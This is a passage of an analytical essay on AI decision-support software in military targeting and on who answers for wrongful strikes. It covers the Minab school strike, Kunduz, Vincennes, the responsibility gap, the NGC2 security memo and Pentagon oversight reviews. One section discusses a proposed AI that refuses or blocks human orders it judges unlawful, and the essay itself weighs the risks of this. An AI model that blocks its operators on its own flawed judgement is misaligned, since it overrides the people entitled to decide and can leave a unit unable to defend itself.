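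Shany and Shereshevsky do not think their objection carries over directly to decision-support systems. A soldier who defers to a recommendation can still formally reject it, and they consider this enough to preserve human agency. They point out that soldiers have always faced heavy pressure and courts still hold them responsible. This is a fair reply to the claim that decision support is no different from an autonomous weapon, but the formal ability to refuse is weak protection for the people in the clinic. Orwell changed his mind because he could see the man. The rocket crew is just as free to hold its fire, but it has only a set of coordinates, which gives it no reason to do so.

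### Machines that refuse orders

Grimal and Pollard ask the reverse question, whether machines should be able to refuse human orders. They argue that a commander must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and that this will sometimes mean using an AI system if one is available. They also think that a system that can check a target must be able to refuse orders.

Their design puts each order through several checks:

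1. The system authenticates the order.
2. It checks that the target is military, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and that the commander has taken all practicable precautions. It repeats these checks as the situation changes.
3. It compares the order with treaties, military manuals and the rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the person giving it is acting out of revenge or fear.
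4. It lets the order proceed or refuses it. A refusal can be a warning that allows the person to repeat the order, a rejection of that order alone, or a rejection that also blocks similar ones.

A machine like this would not fear a court martial or the contempt of its comrades, and it could check every order without getting tired. It would have helped with the clinic if it had had the crew's map and compared it with the label. It could also apply restrictions in the rules of engagement that are stricter than the law, which a tired officer might forget.

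But Grimal and Pollard assume a future system that can do things current ones may not be able to do, such as reliably judge whether civilian harm is excessive. They also underestimate how much the checks depend on good data. They suggest that their system might have saved Iran Air Flight 655 by detecting the airliner's identification signal, but the Vincennes did receive that signal, and it did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. A system that read the official database before the Minab strike would have found the target listed as a naval facility and approved the order. Machine refusal is useful when the checking system has information that the people behind the order lack or have overlooked, but a system that relies on the same records will approve orders based on errors in them.

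Blocking similar orders has its own risk, because if the checking system is the one that is wrong, a unit under attack might be unable to defend itself. A warning that a person can override, with a record of who did so, seems a better place to start.

### What troops say they would do

Evidence about obedience to unlawful orders is limited, and most of it concerns orders that are plainly wrong. *The duty to disobey (an order to conduct an unlawful nuclear strike)*, a forum post, summarises a 2025 poll of about 800 US troops. The account is second-hand and gives little detail about the method, so the figures are best treated as rough. Only 9% of the troops said they would obey any order they were given. When asked for a reason to disobey, 26% mentioned harm to civilians without prompting, the most common answer.

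The troops' answers about a specific order were much less reassuring. When the pollsters asked them whether they would drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% said they would obey. It is hard to think of a more plainly illegal order. Many people who accept the duty to disobey in principle apparently do not apply it to a particular order, or assume someone must have a lawful reason for giving it.

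The post also reports that 56% said they would disobey if the pollsters first asked them to think about the duty to refuse unlawful orders. Obedience would then have fallen from 69% to at most 44%, a surprisingly large effect for one question. If 56% were instead the share who would still obey, the fall would be a more believable 13 points. Either way, the reminder made some people less willing to obey, which suggests that training could help with orders of this kind.

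It would do less for the rocket crew. Everyone in the poll knew the target was a city full of civilians, while the crew thinks it is firing at ammunition. A soldier who would refuse to bomb a clinic will still bomb one that the order calls an ammunition store. People also tend to overestimate their courage in surveys, where disobedience has no consequences.

Some experiments have tested how people act on intelligence from software, although the participants were experts and decision-makers, not crews under orders. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a 2022 study by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI had done the intelligence analysis than when human analysts had. They also cite Christopher Whyte's 2023 study of cyber conflict, in which participants were more willing to rely on AI when it assisted human intelligence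 work than when it was the only basis for a decision.

These results suggest that knowing the source of an order's information can affect whether people act on it. A crew that sees only "ammunition store" and an officer's name cannot react to the source. Telling the crew that software proposed the target might make it more willing to ask a question, but could also make it hesitate over correct targets.

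## Who answers for a hybrid decision

If the rocket crew that destroys the clinic has a defence, someone else may still have to answer for the patients' deaths. That could be the officer who approved the target, the officials who demanded so many targets so quickly, the company that built the software or the state whose army fired. A criminal conviction requires one person with a guilty state of mind. A hybrid decision divides the relevant knowledge among many people, so a court might convict none of them for an attack they jointly made possible.

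A war crime is only one of the wrongs that might have occurred.

| Kind of responsibility | Who bears it | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt for a war crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed with intent or, on a disputed view, recklessly |
| Breach of the duty to take precautions | The attacking side, through those who planned or decided the attack | That they left out a check that was practically possible |
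| Military offence or discipline | A service member | Neglect of a duty or breach of a procedure |
| State responsibility | The state | That its forces broke an international obligation |

Failing to check a target properly is unlawful but is not by itself a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab strike, relies on this distinction. It says the US military clearly did not take all feasible precautions, but leaves investigators to establish whether anyone acted deliberately or recklessly.

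### The operator and the staff

Under the Rome Statute, a person commits the war crime of attacking civilians only by intentionally directing an attack at them. A crew that believes it is shelling an ammunition store does not do this, so it would normally be innocent even without the defence of obedience.

The staff who prepared the target would have the same defence against a war crimes charge, but prosecutors could bring a lesser charge under military law. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, a service member commits dereliction of duty by neglecting a duty that he or she knew of or should have known of. An analyst who was told to check a recent image and never opened one could be guilty without intending any harm. But the offence depends on what the army told its staff to do, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would not have neglected a duty if the instructions allowed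 20 seconds.

### Why command responsibility fits badly

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, and that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly. It also requires that the commander knew or should have known of the crime and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

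The doctrine of command responsibility was designed for commanders who let their troops murder prisoners or loot villages. Its "should have known" standard is fairly low, because it covers a commander who never asked what the troops were doing. It also seems to cover one who never asked how often the targeting software was wrong.

But a commander can be liable for failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate committed one. If the analyst, the lawyer and the crew all honestly took the clinic for an ammunition store, none of them committed the crime of attacking civilians, and the commander had no crime to prevent. The software does not count as a subordinate here, because it cannot commit a crime.

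A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with carrying out the attack through the crew. The lower standard would not apply to that charge, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander personally intended to attack civilians. Oddly, a commander who carelessly orders a strike on a clinic is probably not guilty of a war crime, though he could be guilty of one for carelessly overlooking a massacre by his troops.

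### Whether recklessness is enough

A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without justification. For example, an officer sees a warning that the picture of a building is seven years old, thinks there is perhaps a one in five chance that civilians now use it, and approves the strike anyway. The officer hopes to hit soldiers, and so does not intend to hit civilians in the ordinary sense.

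International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough to convict someone. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Its judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule says otherwise. Under that article, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the 2009 case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the court's judges read this as excluding recklessness.

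Criminal liability for hybrid decisions depends largely on whether recklessness is enough for guilt. An officer who approves targets from software will rarely want to kill civilians, but will often know that some of the targets are wrong. If recklessness is enough, that knowledge could support a conviction. If it isn't, an officer who knows about the errors can avoid guilt by hoping that no civilians will be killed.

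Even the wider test leaves it unclear how to count the risk. Suppose a commander thinks that each of 1,000 sites in an old database has a 1% chance of having become civilian. A commander who strikes them all should expect to hit about ten civilian sites. Hitting a civilian site looks unlikely if a court considers one target at a time, but almost certain if it considers the whole list.

It would be more sensible to judge a commander by how much effort it would have taken to reduce the risk than by the whole target list or by single targets. Judging the whole list seems harsh, because almost any large air campaign will include some mistakes. But if each target is judged alone, a commander could approve any number of strikes with the same known flaw, which seems too lenient. Before the Minab strike, a small team might have needed about a day to compare the sites with recent images. A commander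 who knows the list is out of date and refuses to spend that time has a much weaker excuse than one who has no way to improve it.

### Officials who set the pace

A minister who demands 1,000 targets in a day, or an officer who lowers the score at which software marks a man as a militant, may affect more lives than anyone who approves a single strike, but both are hard to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, civilian superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is a more lenient test than the one for military commanders. Both tests require that subordinates committed a crime. Someone who orders a criminal attack is directly liable, but an order to work faster is not an order to attack civilians.

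Setting a threshold might come closer to a crime than setting a deadline does. An official who has test results showing that one in six of the people a new threshold adds are civilians, and who orders attacks on everyone it adds, knows that civilians will die. A prosecutor could argue that this meets even Article 30, since the deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the official intended every attack to hit a militant and did not know which targets were civilians. No international court has yet decided a case like this about targeting software.

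Politics is the more usual way to hold such officials to account. In November 2026, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who had lost his primary, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In one, he accuses Hegseth of dismantling systems for reducing civilian harm that Congress had required, and he connects this with the Minab strike. According to *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, the House was due to hold a procedural vote first on whether to set the measure aside. Impeachment can remove an official without proof of a crime, but its outcome depends heavily on party loyalty. This resolution also combined Minab with disputes over Venezuela, Yemen and the right to start a war.

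### The company that built the software

A developer who helps an army commit war crimes can be criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, the developer must have helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other international courts have accepted that knowing the help would assist the crime is enough. Selling a general-purpose targeting platform meets neither test without further evidence, such as proof that engineers knew a customer was using it to select civilians. Palantir's denial of responsibility for the data in Maven would matter more in a dispute over its contract than in a criminal trial.

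Lawsuits are difficult too. Some families of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, alleging that the system was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims over the military's combat activities in wartime, and the court extended this protection to the contractors. A developer may therefore face little legal risk from the people its product harms. The customer can still refuse to pay or demand changes if it is willing to do so.

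### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified the guilty individual. According to Human Rights Watch, a government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate war crimes by its own forces and prosecute them where appropriate.

State responsibility suits hybrid decisions best, because the knowledge of a state's employees can be added together. The American analyst who noticed the school in 2019 and the commander who approved the strike in 2026 both worked for the United States. Perhaps neither knew enough to be guilty of a crime, but the state had the information and failed to use it.

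Making a state pay is harder. Iran took the Flight 655 case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996, eight years after the deaths, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, about $249,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Iran relied partly on a treaty of friendship with the United States that Washington ended after 2018, so it would have more trouble bringing the Minab case to the same court. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court.

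### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty is moral as well as legal. Andreas Matthias argues in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the actions of a machine that learns. His premise is that we can fairly blame people for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. A machine that learns changes its own rules in use, so its manufacturer can no longer foresee what it will do, and its operator never could.

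Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmer for choices the system made after learning from experience, or the commander for choices he could not control. Blaming the machine makes no sense because nobody can punish it. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

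Anyone who fields a system they cannot assess is arguably answerable for that choice. A person who releases an unpredictable dog in a playground can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. A general who sends an untested target-finder to war knows that its errors are unknown, which is a reason to wait. If the system tested well and the general uses it under the test conditions, but it still fails and kills someone, nobody may be to blame, as when a well-designed bridge collapses in an extraordinary flood.

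This reply deals with much of the problem but has two weaknesses. Fielding a system carelessly is a different wrong from killing a particular family, and may seem too small a wrong to account for their deaths. Armies also usually split the decision to field a system among several people and offices. One office buys the software, another tests it, a headquarters connects it to an old database, and a commander who has never seen the test results orders the staff to use it, so each can point to another's approval.

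Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that act on their own. With decision-support software, a person approves each strike, but that approval does not necessarily close the responsibility gap. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, follows the software through the stages of targeting. It argues that, long before anyone authorises an attack, the software can shape and weaken the human judgement on which legal precautions depend. If Dorsey and Bo are right, a court would need to look beyond the final approval and establish who chose the tool, what it did not display and how many recommendations the approver handled that day.

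Minab is a poor example of the gap Matthias described, because nobody needed to understand a neural network to correct an old database label. Responsibility is hard to assign there because so many people each contributed a little, which can happen in any large organisation.

### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to trace, blame may still fall on a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public criticism fell on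 the operators and the pilots.

The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director fits her account well, because other people had created the hazard. An officer who approves names from Lavender could be in the same position, since the record would include his login but might omit the reasons for the threshold.

Elish's idea has limits. The person nearest to an accident is sometimes at fault, as the Vincennes adviser arguably was when he passed on an altitude without looking at his console. Blame can also move away from the nearest person. After Minab, nobody has publicly accused the missile crew, and much of the discussion has been about excessive reliance on AI. That explanation can protect senior people, because "the staff trusted the software" leaves out who told them to hurry and who cut the teams that might have checked.

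### What the UN mission found about Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, on the school in Minab and a sports centre in Lamerd. The United States denies that it struck Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The report is not binding, but courts could eventually use its findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

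The mission found that the school building in Minab was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. It also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and it saw no evidence of military use. It then concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

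The first two steps support a breach of the duty to verify, which seems very likely on the public evidence. The third is more difficult because awareness is a fact about a person's mind, yet the mission attributes it to the United States as a whole. CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence is the best public evidence that particular people knew of a risk. But it concerns the target list in general, so it again raises the question of whether a court should judge the risk of one strike or of a thousand.

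The accounts also differ about what the planners believed. According to the Straits Times article, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry instead cited an old classification of the site as a naval facility. Both accounts could be true, but they would matter differently in a trial, because a new report about a commander would have given someone a reason to look at the building that week, while planners could have used an old label without thinking about it.

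The mission called the crime "launching an indiscriminate attack", although it thought that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. An accurate attack can still be indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch explains that the term covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and a school without soldiers is not a military objective. But the First Additional Protocol treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified that treaty, so the mission's finding needs support from customary law, where the required state of mind is less settled.

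Some legal commentators were unconvinced by the UN mission's war crimes analysis. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticizes it, although the paper also calls the attack on Iran a crime of aggression and says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. The mission had limited evidence because it did not have American answers to its questions or the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

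In June, President Trump cited an investigation into the strike when he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. Even if he is right, somebody may still have been reckless, or the military may have failed to take feasible precautions.

### Kunduz, where soldiers were punished but not tried

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The coordinates they received led to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched the description and chose the hospital. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list on board. They sent the building's coordinates to a headquarters shortly before firing, but nobody there recognised them in time.

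General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, presented the results of the inquiry in April 2016. It found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with penalties such as reprimands, counselling and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. Votel said that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts, and that these people had not known they were hitting a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières considered the punishments far too light given the deaths and called for an independent inquiry.

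Votel's explanation reflects the narrow view in the dispute over recklessness. It also shows how the kinds of responsibility separate in practice, since the military acknowledged breaches of the law, disciplined individuals and paid families without calling anyone a criminal. The condolence payments, about $6,000 for a death, were not compensation for a legal wrong.

Responsibility was in some ways easier to assign for Kunduz. The crew could see the building, talked to troops on the ground and had a procedure for checking the no-strike list, so investigators could compare what each person did with what he should have done. In Minab, the equivalent mistakes were spread over years and several agencies. But the military also published a redacted report on Kunduz within seven months, which allowed outsiders to dispute the punishments. More than eight months after Minab, outsiders had no such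 report.

### The unpublished Pentagon report

The Pentagon gave the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. The investigators sent findings to Central Command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting. An official told CNN that the work then continued because the layers of mistakes went back years, which plausibly explains some of the delay. But officials later told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff they planned to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Nobody had made a final decision on timing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries the Bloomberg account. The Pentagon said only that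 the investigation was continuing.

Members of Congress tried several ways to make the Pentagon publish its investigation of the Iran school strike. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October.

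The annual defence bill might accomplish more. A provision by Representative Sara Jacobs in the House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could put off the deadline by calling the inquiry unfinished. The committee would also not have to publish what it received. A fixed date and a required public summary would work better. The Senate's draft also sought to force the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. In October, negotiators were still combining the two bills.

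Later in November, after the election, Iran's Mehr news agency reported that the Pentagon still described its inquiry as under way. Without the inquiry's report, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Minab deserves a trial, a reprimand or an apology for being wrongly blamed.

### What unexplained outcomes may do to trust

A soldier who can't verify an order relies partly on the belief that a superior who gives a bad one will answer for it. Soldiers who see a strike kill more than 100 children, and never learn who approved it or what the military changed, could reasonably start to doubt this. Some might question the next order more closely, while others might decide that being careful doesn't matter because nobody is held to account. Both effects are conjecture, and many soldiers may trust a commander they know and pay little attention to a report from another headquarters.

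Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler gives the conjecture some support. He found that people are more willing to accept police and court decisions when they think the procedures are fair, even if the outcome goes against them. But he mainly studied civilians, who don't face a court martial for disagreeing. To find out whether Minab has affected trust, researchers would have to ask soldiers who use these systems, preferably before and after the report appears.

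The evidence about candour is more direct. A source told CNN that the Pentagon had avoided the usual intelligence review of Minab because of what happened in 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The assessment contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. This explanation comes from one unnamed source, but analysts could easily conclude that reporting an unwelcome finding is risky. The military depends on such reports to correct its target lists.

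A case that did not involve AI suggests that publishing a report may not be enough. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's inquiry concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent loss of life, CBS News reported in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has told Congress that leaders ignored warnings about the post's thin defences. In November, the Army briefed at least three families on a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, and several relatives still complained of a lack of accountability. Grieving relatives do not represent soldiers in general, but a Minab report that blacked out who dismissed the alerts, and why, would probably meet the same reaction.

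## The offices that vouch for command software

A soldier who cannot test the software behind an order relies on people whose job is to test it, secure it and inspect the organisations that use it. In September 2025 one of those people wrote a blunt warning about a command system the US Army was building for its combat units. In 2026 two government watchdogs published reviews of whether the Pentagon offices responsible for AI and for protecting civilians were doing their jobs.

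### The Army's memo on its new command system

The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Troops can open planning tools, data models and communication apps on wireless tablets, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Raises Security Concerns Over Next-Gen Command Platform Prototype*. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a contract worth nearly $100 million to develop the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award, according to Stone (2025), who covered the memo for Reuters.

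Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorising official for the prototype, signed the memo on 5 September. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that Chiulli found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". The memo reportedly called the system a "black box", meaning that reviewers could not see who had permission to do what, what users were doing, or whether the software itself was secure. This differs from the phrase's usual meaning of a neural network whose reasoning nobody can read.

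*Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, Particle.news' digest of the press coverage, reports that any authorised user of the prototype could reach all its data, that it kept no log of activity, and that several outside companies' applications had severe vulnerabilities. Chiulli concluded that an enemy might get into the prototype and stay unnoticed, and that the Army should treat it as a "very high risk" (Reuters, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, 2025).

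### What investigators could not have reconstructed

Suppose an artillery crew shells a farmhouse because the shared map shows a mortar there, and the shells kill a family. Investigators would want to know how the mortar got onto the map.

| What is missing | What investigators could not establish |
|---|---|
| Limits on users' permissions | Which few people were able to add or move the mortar |
| A log of activity | Who did so, when, and who looked at the entry before the crew fired |
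| Secure software | Whether the entry and the log are genuine |

Each gap makes the others worse. If 2,000 people could edit the map and nobody logged their edits, investigators would have to rely on what those people remembered. With a log, they might find that a sergeant had added the mortar at 14.02. But if an enemy could have been inside the system, the sergeant could reasonably say that someone else had used the account, and nobody could prove otherwise. Good records expose operators who make errors, but they also protect the rest. If only 12 people had permission to change the map, the other 1,988 would be cleared at once.

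Even if these gaps were fixed, investigators would need more than access logs to examine a decision that involved both an officer and a model. An access log might show that the officer opened a target file, but not which version of the model had ranked the target, what data the model had used or what else was on the screen. Engineers would have to store that information separately. Investigators would still need the access log to connect the model's output to the person who acted on it.

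### The replies, and what the Army fixed

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true even though the system as a whole was insecure, because the memo also covered the applications running on the platform. According to Particle.news, Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that most of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work.

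These replies are plausible. The problems were familiar, and it is much better to find them in a prototype than in a war. The memo is also some evidence that the Army's internal checks work, because an official with the authority to object did so within weeks of the first tests. But the assurances come from the people who run or sell the system, and soldiers learned of the warning only because someone leaked it. An independent retest, with a short public summary, would have given soldiers better reason to believe the repairs worked.

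Soldiers were already using the system. They fired 26 missions with M777 howitzers in a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, which Anduril publicised on 30 September. A gun crew could see whether the system delivered usable coordinates in time, but not whether an outsider could change them.

*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (Myers, 2025) reports that some people objected to the memo itself, because they thought an Army trying to cut bureaucracy should raise such concerns in a discussion, not in writing. A discussion may well get a flaw fixed sooner, but it leaves no record for the next official to consult, and a soldier harmed by the flaw could not show that anyone had known about it. The Army could do both by discussing the flaw immediately and writing the memo the next day.

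By August 2026, NGC2 had grown to include more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army leaders told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded vendors who could not meet the requirements. The exclusions are encouraging if the Army applies the rule consistently, but the claim that security came first is hard to reconcile with a prototype that kept no activity log. DefenseScoop (2026) spoke with dozens of soldiers who tried the system at a large exercise that summer and found that they liked its live location tracking and some of its AI applications. Soldiers are the best judges of whether a tool is useful, but they can't tell whether it is secure by using it on a tablet.

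### A directive for weapons, memos for everything else

The best-known American rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

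The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American officials say that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not control each engagement by hand. For example, a commander might exercise enough judgement over a ship's missile defences by deciding when to switch them on. The other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test weapons realistically, and operators must be trained. The controls must be understandable to a trained person and show what the system is doing. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

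These rules mostly don't cover decision-support software. The directive applies to weapon systems, which includes software that cues targets inside a missile launcher but probably not a program that ranks the same targets on a headquarters computer. The launcher that fires on the chosen target may still be covered as a semi-autonomous weapon. But an operator who picks the top entry on a machine's list has "selected" a target in the directive's sense, and the directive doesn't require anyone to test how the list was made. In the farmhouse example, the crew's launcher could have passed every test even though nobody had tested their map.

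For decision support, the Pentagon relies on less binding guidance. It adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a 2021 memorandum set out six "Responsible AI" tenets, covering areas such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned these into 64 lines of effort. Alissa Czyz directed a review of this work for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she said that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction". She added that everyone involved understood they were important, but that they were not rules.

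### What the January 2026 strategy asks for

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the review Czyz directed, he called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, set new development timelines and ordered the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. Responsible AI remains official policy, but under the strategy the department should use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and should treat objectivity as a primary criterion when buying models.

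There is a decent case for the clause on suppliers. Elected governments are better placed than companies to decide which lawful operations an army carries out, and an operator would not want a program to refuse a request halfway through a mission because of a company's terms of use. But a supplier's restriction may reflect its engineers' knowledge of where the model fails. If a company forbids using its chatbot to identify targets because the chatbot makes things up, removing the restriction from the contract doesn't make the chatbot more accurate. The Pentagon would need its own testers to find the failures the company already knew about.

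The order to measure effects on missions could help or harm operators, depending on what officials count. A unit that reports only how many targets it processed per hour will look better when it skips checks. If the unit also has to report how many nominations turned out to be wrong, operators would get some of the error rates they now lack.

### Three people and 378 uses of AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its review on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI office had reported 378 uses of AI across the department by February. The division meant to support their responsible use had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort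 were still incomplete.

If the three staff spent two working days on each use of AI, they would need 252 days, roughly a working year. Ten people would need about 76 days. The division does not inspect every system, because the Pentagon leaves that to the military services and agencies that use them. Those organisations still need advice, but the working council where they were supposed to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap.

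The division's officials told GAO that they had to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also clearing away policy barriers. These aims can conflict when a system is doubtful, because the same few people have to decide whether to reassure its users or slow it down. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole AI office under the official in charge of research and engineering to "drive AI adoption", according to the order quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The head of the office used to report directly to the deputy secretary. The move may bring the office closer to the engineers who test things, but its warnings now have to go through one more official to reach the deputy secretary.

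GAO also surveyed officials about ten projects, including tools that identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these problems are overall, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in real operations, which may be a good sign, since testers are supposed to find risks. The other four projects deserve at least as much attention, because either they were unusually safe or nobody had looked hard enough for risks.

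For an operator, the three "don't know" answers matter most. A target detector that passed its tests in spring can get worse by autumn if the enemy repaints its vehicles. If nobody monitors the detector, the operator will still hear in the briefing that it passed.

The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations that were still open. In a letter of 21 September, three Democratic senators had already written that agencies seemed to put acceleration and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

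### The inspector general on protecting civilians

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed a different set of offices, those carrying out the department's August 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The review covers people and procedures rather than software, but those people might be the ones to notice that a target on a screen is a school. The cuts to their teams before the Minab strike were part of the same reduction in oversight.

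The inspectors found that the department had made progress up to February 2025. It had hired specialists, written policies and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and it had mostly completed seven of the objectives, according to the main text, or six, according to the appendix. That month two senior officials proposed abolishing or sharply cutting the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department had acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm. The department had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline.

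Two losses directly affect what an operator can trust. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, which challenge a plan from the outside and look for mistaken identifications, but it later stopped funding the instructors. The second loss was the database for reports of civilian harm, which would have kept the reports and their lessons in a standard form so that one command could learn from another's mistakes. The database was unfinished, and the inspectors describe it both as on track for October 2025 and as unusable in user tests. The Army abandoned it instead of repairing it. On the day the review came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate certain reports of strikes, according to The Intercept (2026).

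The inspectors also found that the Joint Staff had not set standard levels of confidence for identifying a target before an attack. It had only spread common wording through its doctrine, which is advice rather than an order. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked for nothing more. Suppose one headquarters says "high confidence" when it is wrong about 10% of the time, and another says it when it is wrong about 30% of the time. The crews who receive their targets hear the same words from both. Software makes this worse if its scores enter the order as "high confidence" when nobody has agreed what score the label requires.

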